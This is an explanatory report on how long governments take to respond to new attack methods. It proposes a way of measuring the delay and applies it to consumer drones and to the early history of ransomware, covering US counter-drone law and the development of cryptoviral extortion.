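# How long governments take to respond to novel attack methods

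## What counts as a response, and how the delay is measured

New technologies give people new ways to attack one another. A hobbyist's drone can carry a bomb, and software can lock a hospital out of its files until someone pays. Governments usually respond with a law or regulation, and usually only after someone has shown in public that the method works. Until that rule exists and officials can use it, no specific rule restricts the method. The question is how long that period lasts.

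A single number per case is a poor measure of delay because it depends on which events start and end the count. One commentator may say a government took eight years to deal with a weapon, counting from the first working prototype to the passage of a statute. Another may say six years for the same weapon, counting from the first death to the day the police had the means to enforce that statute. Both are right, but the eight years include a period when there was a warning and no victim, and the six include time officials spent preparing to enforce a law that had already passed.

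Medical researchers have long had this problem with the figure they often cite, that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three estimates agreed on 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process, and one was a sum of figures from separate studies, including a study whose own estimate ran from 6 to 13 years. Even within newborn care, the research behind one advance took 13 years to develop and the research behind another took 21. *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015) adds that few researchers had looked at how the time is divided among the stages, which anyone hoping to shorten the process would need to know. The average can also change. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) asked why a vaccine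 might take 17 months instead of 17 years.

### Five dates and three lags

The remedy is to establish the dates before calculating the delay. Five dates matter for an attack method. The last column of the table gives example dates for a fictional weapon.

| Point in time | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration date | The day someone first publicly shows that the method works, whoever they are and whatever their purpose | 2010 |
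| Harm date | The day someone first uses the method to kill, injure, extort or seriously damage | 2014 |
| First response | The first official act aimed at the method, including guidance and warnings with no legal force | 2015 |
| Binding rule | A law, regulation or order aimed at the method that carries penalties or conditions | 2018 |
| Working defence | The point at which the rule is in force and the people meant to apply it can do so | 2020 |

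Three lags follow by subtraction:

- **Demonstration lag**: from the demonstration date to the binding rule. Here 2018 − 2010 = 8 years.
- **Harm lag**: from the harm date to the binding rule. Here 2018 − 2014 = 4 years.
- **Implementation lag**: from the binding rule to the working defence. Here 2020 − 2018 = 2 years.

Subtracting the harm lag from the demonstration lag gives the time during which the method was public but had harmed nobody, which is four years in the example. If the legislature had passed its law in 2012, the demonstration lag would have fallen to two years and the harm lag to minus two. A negative harm lag means that the rule came before the first victim. Adding the harm lag to the implementation lag gives the time from the first victim to a usable defence, which is six years here.

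The delay is measured from a public demonstration of the attack, or of the capability that makes up the attack. A hobbyist's video counts as much as an army's field trial, because either one shows officials and attackers that the attack is possible. Secret work does not count, and the invention of the underlying technology is too early a starting point.

This report records the date of the first response separately, but none of the three lags ends on that date, because a warning can come within days and change very little. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, makes a similar distinction for robots that run on general AI models. Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations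 do not end the lag. This test is stricter than the table's definition of a first response and somewhat looser than the definition of a binding rule, since a formal review can end without imposing any requirements.

The gap between a binding rule and a working defence can be long, and one statute can have several such gaps. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to the dates that Liu gives for the amended text, the act applies generally from August 2026, but core requirements for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even a rule in force is not a working defence if inspectors lack the equipment or the legal authority to apply it. "Working" here means only that officials can use the rule, and attacks may well continue after that.

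### The pacing problem

Two ideas dominate writing about law and new technology, and both predict long lags. ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* quotes the legal scholar Gary Marchant's short definition of one of them, the pacing problem: "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a book he co-edited, makes the fuller case.

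Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while law is slowing down, so the gap between them must grow. For technology, he points to steady exponential growth in areas such as computing power and biological knowledge. He argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades, and that they tend to write rules for conditions at the time. For example, the US Congress tied a set of duties in a clean-air statute to the existing ozone limit, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that limit periodically. When the agency did so, the duties stopped making sense.

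In the introduction to the same book, Andrew Askland gives one reason the distance matters. Technologies become "locked in" as other systems and habits grow up around them, so a change that would have been cheap at the design stage becomes very expensive.

Marchant has doubling rates for technology, but for law he has only individual examples and the judgement of experts in many fields that rules are falling behind. Even if those experts are right, a doubling time for transistors and the calendar of a legislature have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other to get a lag. In the foreword, Peter French warns that the lag will grow exponentially if it is allowed to increase, but he gives no figure. Bennett Moses had already complained in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) that people who say law fails to "keep up" rarely define keeping up. She suggested looking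 at the rate at which lawmakers and courts clarify or amend the law once a new form of conduct has caused trouble for it, which is close to what the three lags measure.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The other, older idea concerns timing more than speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that a government could control a technology early in its life but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he said, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

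Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Knowledge comes late because an early technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only when people build it at scale and arrange their lives around it. Control weakens over the same years because more firms and users develop an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Collingridge drew mainly on experience with nuclear power and pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, along with the longer history of the car.

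In its extreme form, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology's risks, and Parson thinks history has refuted that. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cleaned them up. Regulation lagged but caught up, which is good enough when the damage is slow and reversible. He also sees a weakness in the first half of the argument, because a new technology can do harm in familiar ways. Even a disruptive invention is made of the same chemical elements.

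This weak point matters a good deal for attack methods. Collingridge was thinking about side effects, which nobody intends and which may take decades to appear. An attack is meant to cause harm, and a public demonstration reveals how it works within hours. From the date of the demonstration, "we could not have known" is therefore a much weaker excuse than it was for air pollution. It still has some force, because officials may know that a method works without knowing how many people will use it or whether a cheaper method will make it irrelevant.

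Like the pacing problem, the dilemma doesn't specify durations. It only puts events in order: control is easy, then the harm becomes clear, then control is hard. Writers on policy still use both ideas as starting points. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), for instance, cites both to explain why AI is hard to regulate. Genus and Stirling found that scholars of responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes much of his practical advice. He wanted governments to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions they could later correct, and choose technologies that still perform tolerably despite mistakes.

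Collingridge's trade-off also means that a long lag is not automatically a failure. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a related choice mathematically. Society can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which risks making a danger irreversible, or by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. A government that waits before regulating may be using the time to find out what the rule should say. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes an unkind description of the alternatives as "reckless action" and "paralysis". With an attack method, however, people can be harmed during the wait, so the harm lag needs a figure separate from the demonstration lag.

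### Traps in measuring

The easiest way to get a misleading lag is to choose the start date after deciding on the conclusion. Someone who wants to show that a government was slow to respond can start from a laboratory prototype or a speculative article, while someone defending the government can start from the first mass-casualty attack. Medical research shows how much the start date can matter. Some studies start from a highly cited paper and work backwards to the first description of the treatment, and Morris and colleagues report that the middle half of one set of results spanned as much as 221 years. People can manipulate the end date just as easily. In the invented example, a minister could cite the 2015 guidance to claim a response within a year.

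The sample is also skewed because people remember and write about the cases in which a government responded slowly and someone died. A method that officials blocked before anyone used it leaves no victims and gets very little press coverage. Averaging the well-known cases therefore overstates how slowly governments usually respond.

A less visible problem is that leaving out methods that have never led to a rule makes governments look faster than they are. In another invented example, people demonstrated ten attack methods in 2010, and by 2026 six had led to a binding rule, each after exactly five years. The average lag among those six is five years. The other four have already waited 16 years, and counting them at 16 raises the average to 9.4 years, which is a minimum because they are still waiting. Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored. Including all four can also mislead. If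 attackers never took up two of them, governments may have been right not to make rules for those two.

A lag is meaningful only for a named jurisdiction, because the demonstration and harm dates are worldwide firsts, whereas a binding rule comes from one government. A country can have a harm lag of ten years without having suffered an attack if the first one happened elsewhere. If an analyst uses the earliest rule passed anywhere, the lag reflects only the fastest government's response.

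The hardest problem in counting responses is that existing law may already cover a new method. Bennett Moses points out that all conduct is already subject to law, and that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. When it is unclear how an old rule applies, a court can often settle the matter without a new statute. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex takes effect. A telex is written like a letter but instantaneous like a telephone call, and the court treated it like a call. A researcher who counted only rules aimed at a particular technology would record an endless delay for the telex. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the larger danger is rushing to govern new things, which can sacrifice the durability and generality of existing law.

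That argument is stronger for punishment than for prevention. A murder statute covers a new weapon from the first day, but it does not require a seller to check who is buying or authorize an airport to stop the weapon in flight. Much of the law that governments eventually write for a new attack method is preventive. The fair procedure is to state, for each method, what prosecutors could already do under general law, and to give a long delay less weight where those powers were most of what was needed.

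### The choice of cases

Four of the cases are well known for slow government responses: consumer drones, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), 3D-printed firearms, and mail-order synthetic DNA. All four have extensive records, so their dates can be checked. But selecting famous cases biases the sample, and these four, picked because they were slow, cannot show that slow responses are normal.

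Other cases therefore serve as a check. Governments responded to poisoned medicine and bombs on aircraft with rules within hours or weeks. Governments or scientists acted on gene splicing, blinding lasers and code-breaking by quantum computers before any attack. Deepfakes, cloned voices and cyberattacks run by AI are recent enough that some of the delays have not yet ended, and for those the entry is the time elapsed so far. The cases are not a random sample, so an average across them would be meaningless, but they can be compared. If the same kind of government took weeks to respond to one method and a decade to respond to another, the general slowness of law cannot be the whole explanation, and the differences between the cases, such as a sudden, visible disaster, are worth examining.

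## Consumer drones

Consumer drones are small remote-controlled aircraft, usually with four rotors and a camera, that anyone can buy in a shop. Most can lift only two to five kilograms, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*. That is enough to carry a grenade or a small bomb, and the drones can fly over fences and police cordons.

The United States responded slowly by almost any measure. It lacked a needed rule, and existing laws written for airliners, telephones and computers also made it a crime for police to interfere with a drone in flight. Congress exempted a few federal departments from these laws in 2016 and 2018, but did not exempt trained local officers until December 2025.

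### From model aircraft to bombs

Violent groups were interested in attacking with remote-controlled aircraft before consumer drones were available. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought two remote-controlled helicopters and looked into using them to spread chemical weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Death Cult Drones, Maybe* describes this as apparently the first documented case of terrorists considering drones for an attack. In August 2002 the Colombian military said it had found nine small remote-controlled planes at a base it captured from the FARC guerrillas, according to a news report reproduced in Schneier's *The Ultimate Terrorist Threat* (2006). Neither group is known to have used its aircraft in an attack.

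Two later dates are better candidates for the demonstration date. The first is December 2008, when the website Gizmodo reported that an American hobbyist had mounted a .45 calibre handgun on a remote-controlled helicopter and fired it, a case the Jamestown Foundation cites. This meets the definition of a demonstration, but hobby helicopters of that time took practice to fly, and an official could reasonably have dismissed the stunt as eccentric gun ownership. The second is September 15, 2013, when an activist from Germany's Pirate Party flew a small quadcopter at an election rally in Dresden and it came down on the stage in front of Chancellor Angela Merkel. The quadcopter was a cheap toy and carried nothing dangerous, but it got past her bodyguards on camera.

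In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a 26-year-old physics graduate from Massachusetts, for planning an attack with remote-controlled planes. He told undercover officers how he would arm the planes with explosives and fly them into the Pentagon and the Capitol, according to *American Indicted in Remote-Controlled Plane Terror Plot* (Thomas and Ryan, 2011). He chose replicas of military jets that were five to seven and a half feet long and could fly at more than 100 miles an hour. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Are model airplanes a terrorist weapon?* noted at the time that federal officials had long known of the risk, but nothing restricted the purchase of such planes.

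In 2015 drones reached two seats of government within three months. On January 26 an off-duty US intelligence employee lost control of a quadcopter, which crashed on the White House grounds. On April 22 staff in Tokyo found a drone carrying a small amount of radioactive sand on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. It had sat there unnoticed for about two weeks after a man protesting against nuclear power landed it.

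The first widely reported deaths came on October 2, 2016, in northern Iraq, when a small Islamic State drone that Kurdish fighters had brought down blew up as they examined it, killing two of them. This report uses that as the harm date, though it may be slightly late, because an FBI official, Scott Brunner, testified in June 2018 that the Islamic State and other groups had been using cheap commercial drones for attacks and reconnaissance for more than two years. The group also filmed its attacks. At the same hearing, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *S. 2836, the Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018* (2019), the chairman played a YouTube video of an Islamic State drone dropping a grenade with some precision.

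Two months after that hearing, on August 4, 2018, drones carrying explosives detonated near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela during a military parade in Caracas. Maduro was unhurt, but several soldiers were injured. The American bill that became law that October was already before the Senate, so the US response had begun before the attack, which is sometimes treated as the moment governments recognized the threat.

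Plots inside the United States have continued. In May 2025 federal agents arrested a former member of the Michigan Army National Guard on the day he allegedly planned to carry out a mass shooting at a military base, after he had launched a drone in support of the plan. In June 2026 prosecutors charged five men over an alleged plot against a cage-fighting show at the White House. The plotters spoke of flying explosives-laden drones at the event and shooting people as they fled, according to court papers cited by Tucker (2026) in *Authorities Say They've Disrupted Planned Drone, Gun Attack on White House*. Soisson (2026) reported in *2 more suspects charged in multi-state White House UFC attack plot* that prosecutors charged two more people within a week.

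In each of these American cases, investigators intervened before an attack, and prosecutors used ordinary criminal law. They needed no drone statute to charge Ferdaus in 2011. But general law could not help an officer who saw a drone already approaching.

### Putting a name to a drone

Congress made drone identification difficult before anyone had seriously tried it. A 2012 aviation law barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, from writing any new rule about model aircraft flown as a hobby under a community organization's safety guidelines. The exemption mostly applied to club members with model planes at the time, but within a few years it also covered a large share of people buying camera drones.

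Despite the 2012 law, the FAA required owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register online from December 21, 2015. A hobbyist named John Taylor sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the law forbade a registration rule for model aircraft. Congress restored registration that December, after hobbyists had been exempt for almost seven months.

Nobody on the ground can read a registration number on a drone 300 feet up, so the FAA created Remote ID, a system in which the drone broadcasts an identifier, its position and speed, and the location of its control station. Angela Stubblefield, an FAA official, told senators in June 2018 that the model-aircraft exemption made it "nearly impossible" to develop such rules. Congress repealed the exemption on October 5, 2018. The FAA proposed Remote ID at the end of 2019 and published the final rule on January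 15, 2021. Pilots had until September 2023 to comply, but the agency delayed enforcement until March 16, 2024, because many owners could not get the equipment in time.

It took twelve years from the 2012 law to get an enforceable electronic identity for an ordinary drone. Electronic identification does little against an attacker, who can switch the broadcast off or build a drone without it. Stubblefield said it would deal with "clueless and careless" pilots, while criminal threats called for powers to stop the aircraft.

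### Why police could not touch it

Those powers barely existed, because US law treats a drone as an aircraft and its control signal as a communication. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) lists the statutes that stood in the way. They correspond roughly to the things an officer might want to do:

| Defensive step | Federal law that could make it a crime |
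|---|---|
| Intercept the signals between drone and pilot | Wiretap Act; Pen/Trap Statute |
| Jam the control link or satellite navigation | Laws on radio and satellite interference |
| Hack into the drone and take over its controls | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Seize, disable or destroy the drone | Aircraft Piracy Act; Aircraft Sabotage Act |

Congress had written none of these laws with drones in mind. The sabotage law was meant to protect passengers, and the wiretap law to protect people on the telephone, but together they gave a $500 quadcopter over a stadium much of the legal protection of an airliner. Even detecting drones was legally risky. Cameras, radar and microphones were generally lawful, but equipment that recorded or decoded the control signal probably was not. Jennifer Daskal, a former White House deputy homeland security adviser, told the Senate that some airport operators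 had been so unsure what was legal that they installed no detection equipment (*Written Testimony of Jennifer Daskal*, 2025).

Senators seem to have been slow to realize this. Ron Johnson, who chaired the 2018 hearing, said he had assumed that the Secret Service could stop a drone threatening the president, and was "shocked" to learn otherwise. In December 2016, Congress had given the Departments of Defense and Energy counter-drone powers to protect some of their own sites and missions. Hayley Chang, a lawyer for the Department of Homeland Security, warned that without equally clear language, her department's officers risked criminal penalties for doing their jobs.

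The Preventing Emerging Threats Act became law on October 5, 2018, as part of the same statute that repealed the model-aircraft exemption. It let the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice track, seize or destroy drones that threatened designated facilities and events, even where listed criminal laws would otherwise forbid it. It did not give local police these powers. At the hearing on the bill, Senator Claire McCaskill of Missouri asked how it would help the people running the Fourth of July parade in Webster Groves, a suburb in her state, and was told that a governor could ask for federal help.

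Federal help against drones was scarce. *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that stadiums and other venues had requested it 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. The 121,000 looks like a broad count of events, and probably few of them faced a real threat. The 77 is consistent with the FBI's capacity, which the trade publication DRONELIFE puts at about 14 major events a year. Meanwhile, the National Football League's count of drone incursions at its stadiums rose from about a dozen in the 2017 season to 2,845 in 2023.

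### Seven years of extensions

The 2018 powers were due to expire after four years, in October 2022. Congress kept extending them, sometimes for only a few months, and by May 2025 there had been eight extensions, according to Daskal. Agencies could not tell how long the powers would last, so they found it hard to justify buying equipment or hiring people.

In April 2022 the Biden administration sent Congress a draft law, the *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal*. It would have let all state and local police forces, and the owners of airports and critical infrastructure, use approved equipment to detect drones. It would have let state and local police bring drones down only under a federally supervised pilot programme, which could add at most 12 agencies a year for five years.

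Congress did not pass it. Senators Gary Peters and Johnson repeatedly offered similar bipartisan bills. Their 2024 version was more cautious still, with six agencies in the first year and no more than thirty over five years, but it also failed. Late in 2024, New Jersey residents reported mysterious drones nightly, and federal agencies sent detection equipment and trained observers. The sightings they reviewed were mostly lawful aircraft, helicopters and drones, but the false alarm publicly showed how little anyone could have done about a real threat. In September 2025, a bipartisan group of governors pressed congressional leaders to act, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Prioritize Public Safety and Homeland Security*.

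The SAFER SKIES Act was signed on December 18, 2025, six months before the World Cup, as part of the annual defence bill. It went much further than the pilot programmes Congress had earlier declined to pass. Any state, local, tribal or territorial police or correctional agency may now detect and bring down drones, provided its officers have completed federal training. The act also extended federal agencies' counter-drone powers to September 2031.

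The two acts are seven years and two months apart, and Congress had a finished draft for the last three years and eight months of that time. It is unclear whether the 2022 draft would have protected many more people by now. If it had passed that autumn, its cap would have allowed up to 48 agencies to bring down drones by mid-2026, close to the number that had trained officers under the new law by then. The delay probably held back detection more, since the 2022 draft would have immediately allowed every police force and airport to detect drones.

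### The case for keeping the powers narrow

Some of the hesitation had respectable reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the 2018 bill in a letter, part of which Johnson read aloud. The ACLU doubted that other departments needed new authority, since the Defense Department could already act against drones. This was not a strong argument, because the Defense Department's authority covered its own sites and missions, not events like the Super Bowl.

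A better objection is that Congress's bill set aside every provision of Title 18, the main federal criminal code, when officers acted against a drone. Critics had suggested narrower exceptions to particular sections. Chang replied that these would leave front-line officers unsure what they could legally do, and that the head of a department would decide in advance, after a risk assessment, which places to protect. Senator James Lankford was still concerned about who would order a seizure at a particular event, which he called "a key constitutional issue". Journalists and protesters also fly drones, and police who dislike being filmed have a motive to treat those drones as threats.

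In response to worries about surveillance, Daskal argued that the information officers need to find a drone is broadly what Remote ID already requires it to broadcast, and that police would need separate legal authority to get a pilot's emails or calls. Her argument is persuasive for drones that obey the rules, but officers have to intercept communications when a drone doesn't. The 2022 draft allowed them to access, without consent, wire, oral or electronic communications "used to control" the aircraft. Privacy therefore depends on how strictly agencies read those words and how soon they delete what they collect.

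There is also a safety argument for restricting the use of force against drones. Witnesses in New Jersey mistook several crewed aircraft for drones, and Daskal said people would probably have died if local officers had been free to shoot. Shooting down a correctly identified drone over a packed stadium could still drop debris on the crowd. These risks justify training and strict conditions on force, but they do not explain why airports had to wait years for permission to detect drones.

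The rule that now governs local police requires officers to judge a threat credible before acting against a drone, and to respond proportionately. They may not use their powers solely to monitor or disrupt people exercising First Amendment rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Nor may they use them solely to gather evidence for a prosecution, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Some breaches carry fines of up to $150,000.

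### A power that few officers can use

Local police could not use SAFER SKIES on the day it passed because they first needed certified officers and a list of approved equipment. The Justice Department had until June 2026 to write the training rules and missed that deadline slightly. Its interim final rule, a type that agencies can put into force before the public has commented, took effect on July 1, almost three weeks into the World Cup.

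The new act left in place another law requiring a licence to transmit, so a certified officer using an approved jammer could still have been transmitting illegally. On July 2 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized these transmissions and ruled that trained officers acting under the act would not be liable for jamming, according to the FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* (2026). The authorization lasts only 180 days, according to the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026), so it expires at the end of December 2026 unless the commission renews it. The wireless industry's trade group, CTIA, has asked the commission to reconsider its reading of the jamming law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

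As a workaround for the tournament, officials swore in about 60 state and local officers from the 11 host cities as temporary federal officers, so they could use federal powers under federal supervision. The officers first trained at a national centre that President Trump had ordered in June 2025, six months before the act. The FBI's *Announcement of the NCUTC and Initial Training* (2025) scheduled the centre's first three-week course for that October.

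The counter-drone effort seems to have worked, at least against hobbyists. Authorities recorded more than 600 incursions into restricted airspace around US venues by June 20. By the end of the tournament the FBI had detected almost 1,600 drones, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026), and officers had seized more than 700. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) calls the effort the most comprehensive of its kind in US history, which is presumably true, though earlier efforts set a low standard. CSIS observed during the tournament that very few of the pilots were malicious, so the system has not yet been tested against a determined attacker.

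Few officers outside the host cities have been trained. By July 1 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck* (Rohlfing, 2026) counts more than 18,500 police and correctional agencies in the country, so about one in 400 had anyone qualified to bring a drone down. The FBI expects to train about 150 people a year, and at that rate training one officer from each agency would take more than 120 years.

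The FBI expects most agencies only to detect drones, which takes an officer a 90-minute online course to learn, and larger forces can lend their teams to smaller ones. A programme to bring drones down often costs around $500,000, which many small towns would never spend. But a force that can only detect a hostile drone can do little except warn the pilot and call for help, and these incidents are often over in minutes. Rohlfing, a US Navy officer, proposes that the FBI certify instructors and that states run the courses to a federal standard. In a more modest request, 29 governors sent a letter on October 6, 2026 asking for more places at the training centre, regional training, a course for prison staff, and wider access for the National Guard, as Walsh reported in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (2026). A month later, the Department of Transportation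 was still setting up a process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

### Japan, Germany and the lags

Japan responded much faster than the United States after a drone landed in Tokyo, three months after the White House crash. In September 2015 its parliament restricted drone flights over crowded districts and near airports, with fines for offenders, and the restrictions took effect that December. In March 2016, 11 months after the landing, it passed a second law that banned flights over listed sites such as the prime minister's office and nuclear plants and allowed police to disable or destroy a drone that broke the ban. The nearest American equivalent, the 2018 act, also protected designated sites and came three years and eight months after the White House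 crash.

Germany, where the Merkel flight took place, had a response time between the other two. A federal regulation in force from April 2017 banned drones over crowds and government buildings, and from that October owners had to put their name and address on any drone heavier than 250 grams.

The table gives the lags in years, with both demonstration dates and the harm date of October 2, 2016.

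| Binding rule | Demonstration lag from December 2008 | Demonstration lag from September 2013 | Harm lag | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US registration, December 2015 | 7.0 | 2.3 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| US federal powers, October 2018 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 2.0 | under 1 |
| US Remote ID, January 2021 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| US local police powers, December 2025 | 17.0 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 0.5 to the rule; unfinished for most agencies |
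| Japan, flight limits, September 2015 | 6.8 | 2.0 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| Japan, police powers, March 2016 | 7.3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | under 0.1 |
| Germany, flight limits and labels, April 2017 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving the start date from 2008 to 2013 shortens every demonstration lag by a little under five years, but the choice of which rule counts as the response matters more. Registration supports the claim that the US government acted before anyone had died, but it would not have stopped any attack, and it was void for hobbyists for much of 2017. The fair figure for a president or a Super Bowl crowd is the two-year harm lag of the 2018 act. For the parade in Webster Groves, it is 9.2 years plus the time until a trained officer is close enough to help.

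## Ransomware

Depending on the start date chosen, the measured lag in government responses to ransomware can vary by more than twenty years, compared with about five years for drones. The first extortion by file-locking software took place in 1989, two researchers fixed the method's central weakness in 1996, and ransomware became a mass crime only in 2013.

Ransomware usually encrypts a victim's files, scrambling them so that only someone with a secret key can read them. The attackers demand a ransom for the key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, so even a victim with good backups has a reason to pay.

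### From floppy disks to public keys

In December 1989 about 20,000 people received a floppy disk in the post labelled as information about AIDS. Its program counted how many times the computer started. At around the ninetieth start, it hid the directories, scrambled the file names and displayed a demand for at least $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. Investigators traced the disks to Joseph Popp, an American biologist. British prosecutors charged him with 11 counts of blackmail, but he was mentally unfit to stand trial, according to Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*.

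The AIDS Trojan was easy to undo. It didn't alter the contents of files, and it used symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The program had to contain that key, so analysts could find it, and free repair tools soon followed. Eddy Willems, a Belgian who had received one of the disks, later said in CIO Africa's *A history of ransomware* that he never expected ransomware to become "such a trend".

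Adam Young and Moti Yung, then at Columbia University, removed the weakness with public-key encryption, which uses a pair of keys. Anyone can lock data with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. Young and Yung (2017), in *Cryptovirology*, describe the attack they had presented at a security conference in May 1996:

1. The attacker creates a key pair, puts the public key in the malicious program and keeps the private key.
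2. On each victim's computer, the program makes a random symmetric key and encrypts the files with it.
3. The program encrypts that symmetric key with the public key and erases the original.
4. The victim sends the attacker the encrypted key along with the payment.
5. The attacker decrypts it with the private key and sends back the symmetric key, which unlocks that victim's files and nobody else's.

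An analyst who takes the program apart finds only the public key, which can't decrypt the files. A victim who pays can't help other victims recover theirs. Young and Yung demonstrated the attack with a working version they had built on a Macintosh.

Few people took the attack seriously. Some told the two researchers that it achieved no more than deleting a hard drive, and others said that no victim would ever pay. When the researchers published a book on the subject in 2004, a specialist in computer viruses judged it to be of "little practical use".

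### A dormant demonstration

The attack demonstrated in 1996 worked, despite the sceptics' doubts, but for some years they were right that criminals could do little with it. Open Forum names two missing conditions, a way to communicate that police could not easily monitor and a way to collect money outside financial regulation. Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, met the first condition in 2004. The second took longer. According to Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga*, Young and Yung had proposed that the attacker demand electronic money, which did not yet exist. A few banks were in fact trying it out, but hardly any victim could have used it.

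In 2005 criminals used a program called GPCode to encrypt files and demanded $100 to $200 through e-gold, an online payment service. Later versions used public-key encryption. But e-gold was a company with accounts and records, and American prosecutors indicted it in 2007. Kaspersky notes that between 2007 and 2010 the common form of ransomware was the "blocker", which locked the screen without encrypting files. Many victims paid small sums by premium-rate text message.

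Bitcoin appeared in 2009. No company can refuse or reverse a Bitcoin payment, although a public ledger records every transfer, which makes Bitcoin less anonymous than its reputation suggests. CryptoLocker, which began spreading in September 2013, combined Bitcoin payments with strong public-key encryption and usually demanded about $300 within three days. The FBI estimated that victims paid more than $27 million in the first two months.

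Ransomware had probably been held back by more than the lack of a payment method. CryptoLocker accepted prepaid cards as well as bitcoin, and it reached its victims through a large network of computers that its operators already controlled. Young and Yung point out that in 1995 the typical home computer was not always online. Still, the crime grew enormously once bitcoin was easy to buy, although nobody had improved much on the 1996 design.

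Even a government that believed Young and Yung in 1996 would have had no obvious law to pass, because banning public-key encryption would have crippled online banking and shopping. The two researchers recommended regular backups and searching for encryption code in places where it did not belong. A 2003 US health-privacy rule required hospitals to keep backup plans, though for general reasons. An attack that has been demonstrated but not yet used is more useful for showing governments what to watch for. In March 2013, six months before CryptoLocker appeared, the US Treasury told bitcoin exchanges that anti-money-laundering rules applied to them. Most criminals eventually need an exchange to get ordinary money, but the gangs used foreign exchanges that ignored the rules.

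### Prosecutors already had a law

American prosecutors could charge ransomware attackers without a dedicated statute, because extortion and damaging someone else's computer were already crimes. In September 2008, five years before CryptoLocker, Congress closed a small gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The act had covered threats to damage a computer, and the amendment added demands for money over damage already done to make the extortion possible, which closely describes ransomware.

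The first official response to CryptoLocker was also quick. The US government's computer emergency team published a warning in November 2013, about two months after the attacks began. In June 2014 police forces from several countries took over the network that spread the program, and US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with running it. They have never been able to try him, because he is in Russia. The same difficulty persists because most of the groups that attack Britain are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026).

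State legislatures passed new criminal laws against ransomware. In February 2016 the Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in Los Angeles paid $17,000 in bitcoin to recover its systems. That September California made it a specific crime, punishable by up to four years in prison, to introduce ransomware into a computer to extort money. The law made it easier to charge suspects but did not help authorities arrest them or make hospitals harder to attack. The US Department of Health and Human Services may have had more practical effect that year with a fact sheet telling hospitals that encryption of patient records by ransomware counts as a data breach under health-privacy law, even if nobody has copied the records. Young and Yung considered this a significant change, because "breach" had previously meant that data had been taken out of the organization.

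### WannaCry and the sanctions warning

In May 2017, WannaCry became the first ransomware outbreak to cause a worldwide emergency. It spread between computers without anyone opening an attachment and locked more than 200,000 machines in over 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. WannaCry exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the outbreak, but many organizations had not installed it.

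Governments responded to the WannaCry outbreak in several ways but passed very little binding law on ransomware. Britain spent more on hospital computer security. The White House published its process for deciding when agencies may keep software flaws secret, but a bill to put such a process into law did not pass. The United States blamed North Korea and later charged one of its programmers. Governments may have passed so little law partly because WannaCry looked like a failure of patching and of spy agencies. As extortion, it earned its makers only about $140,000.

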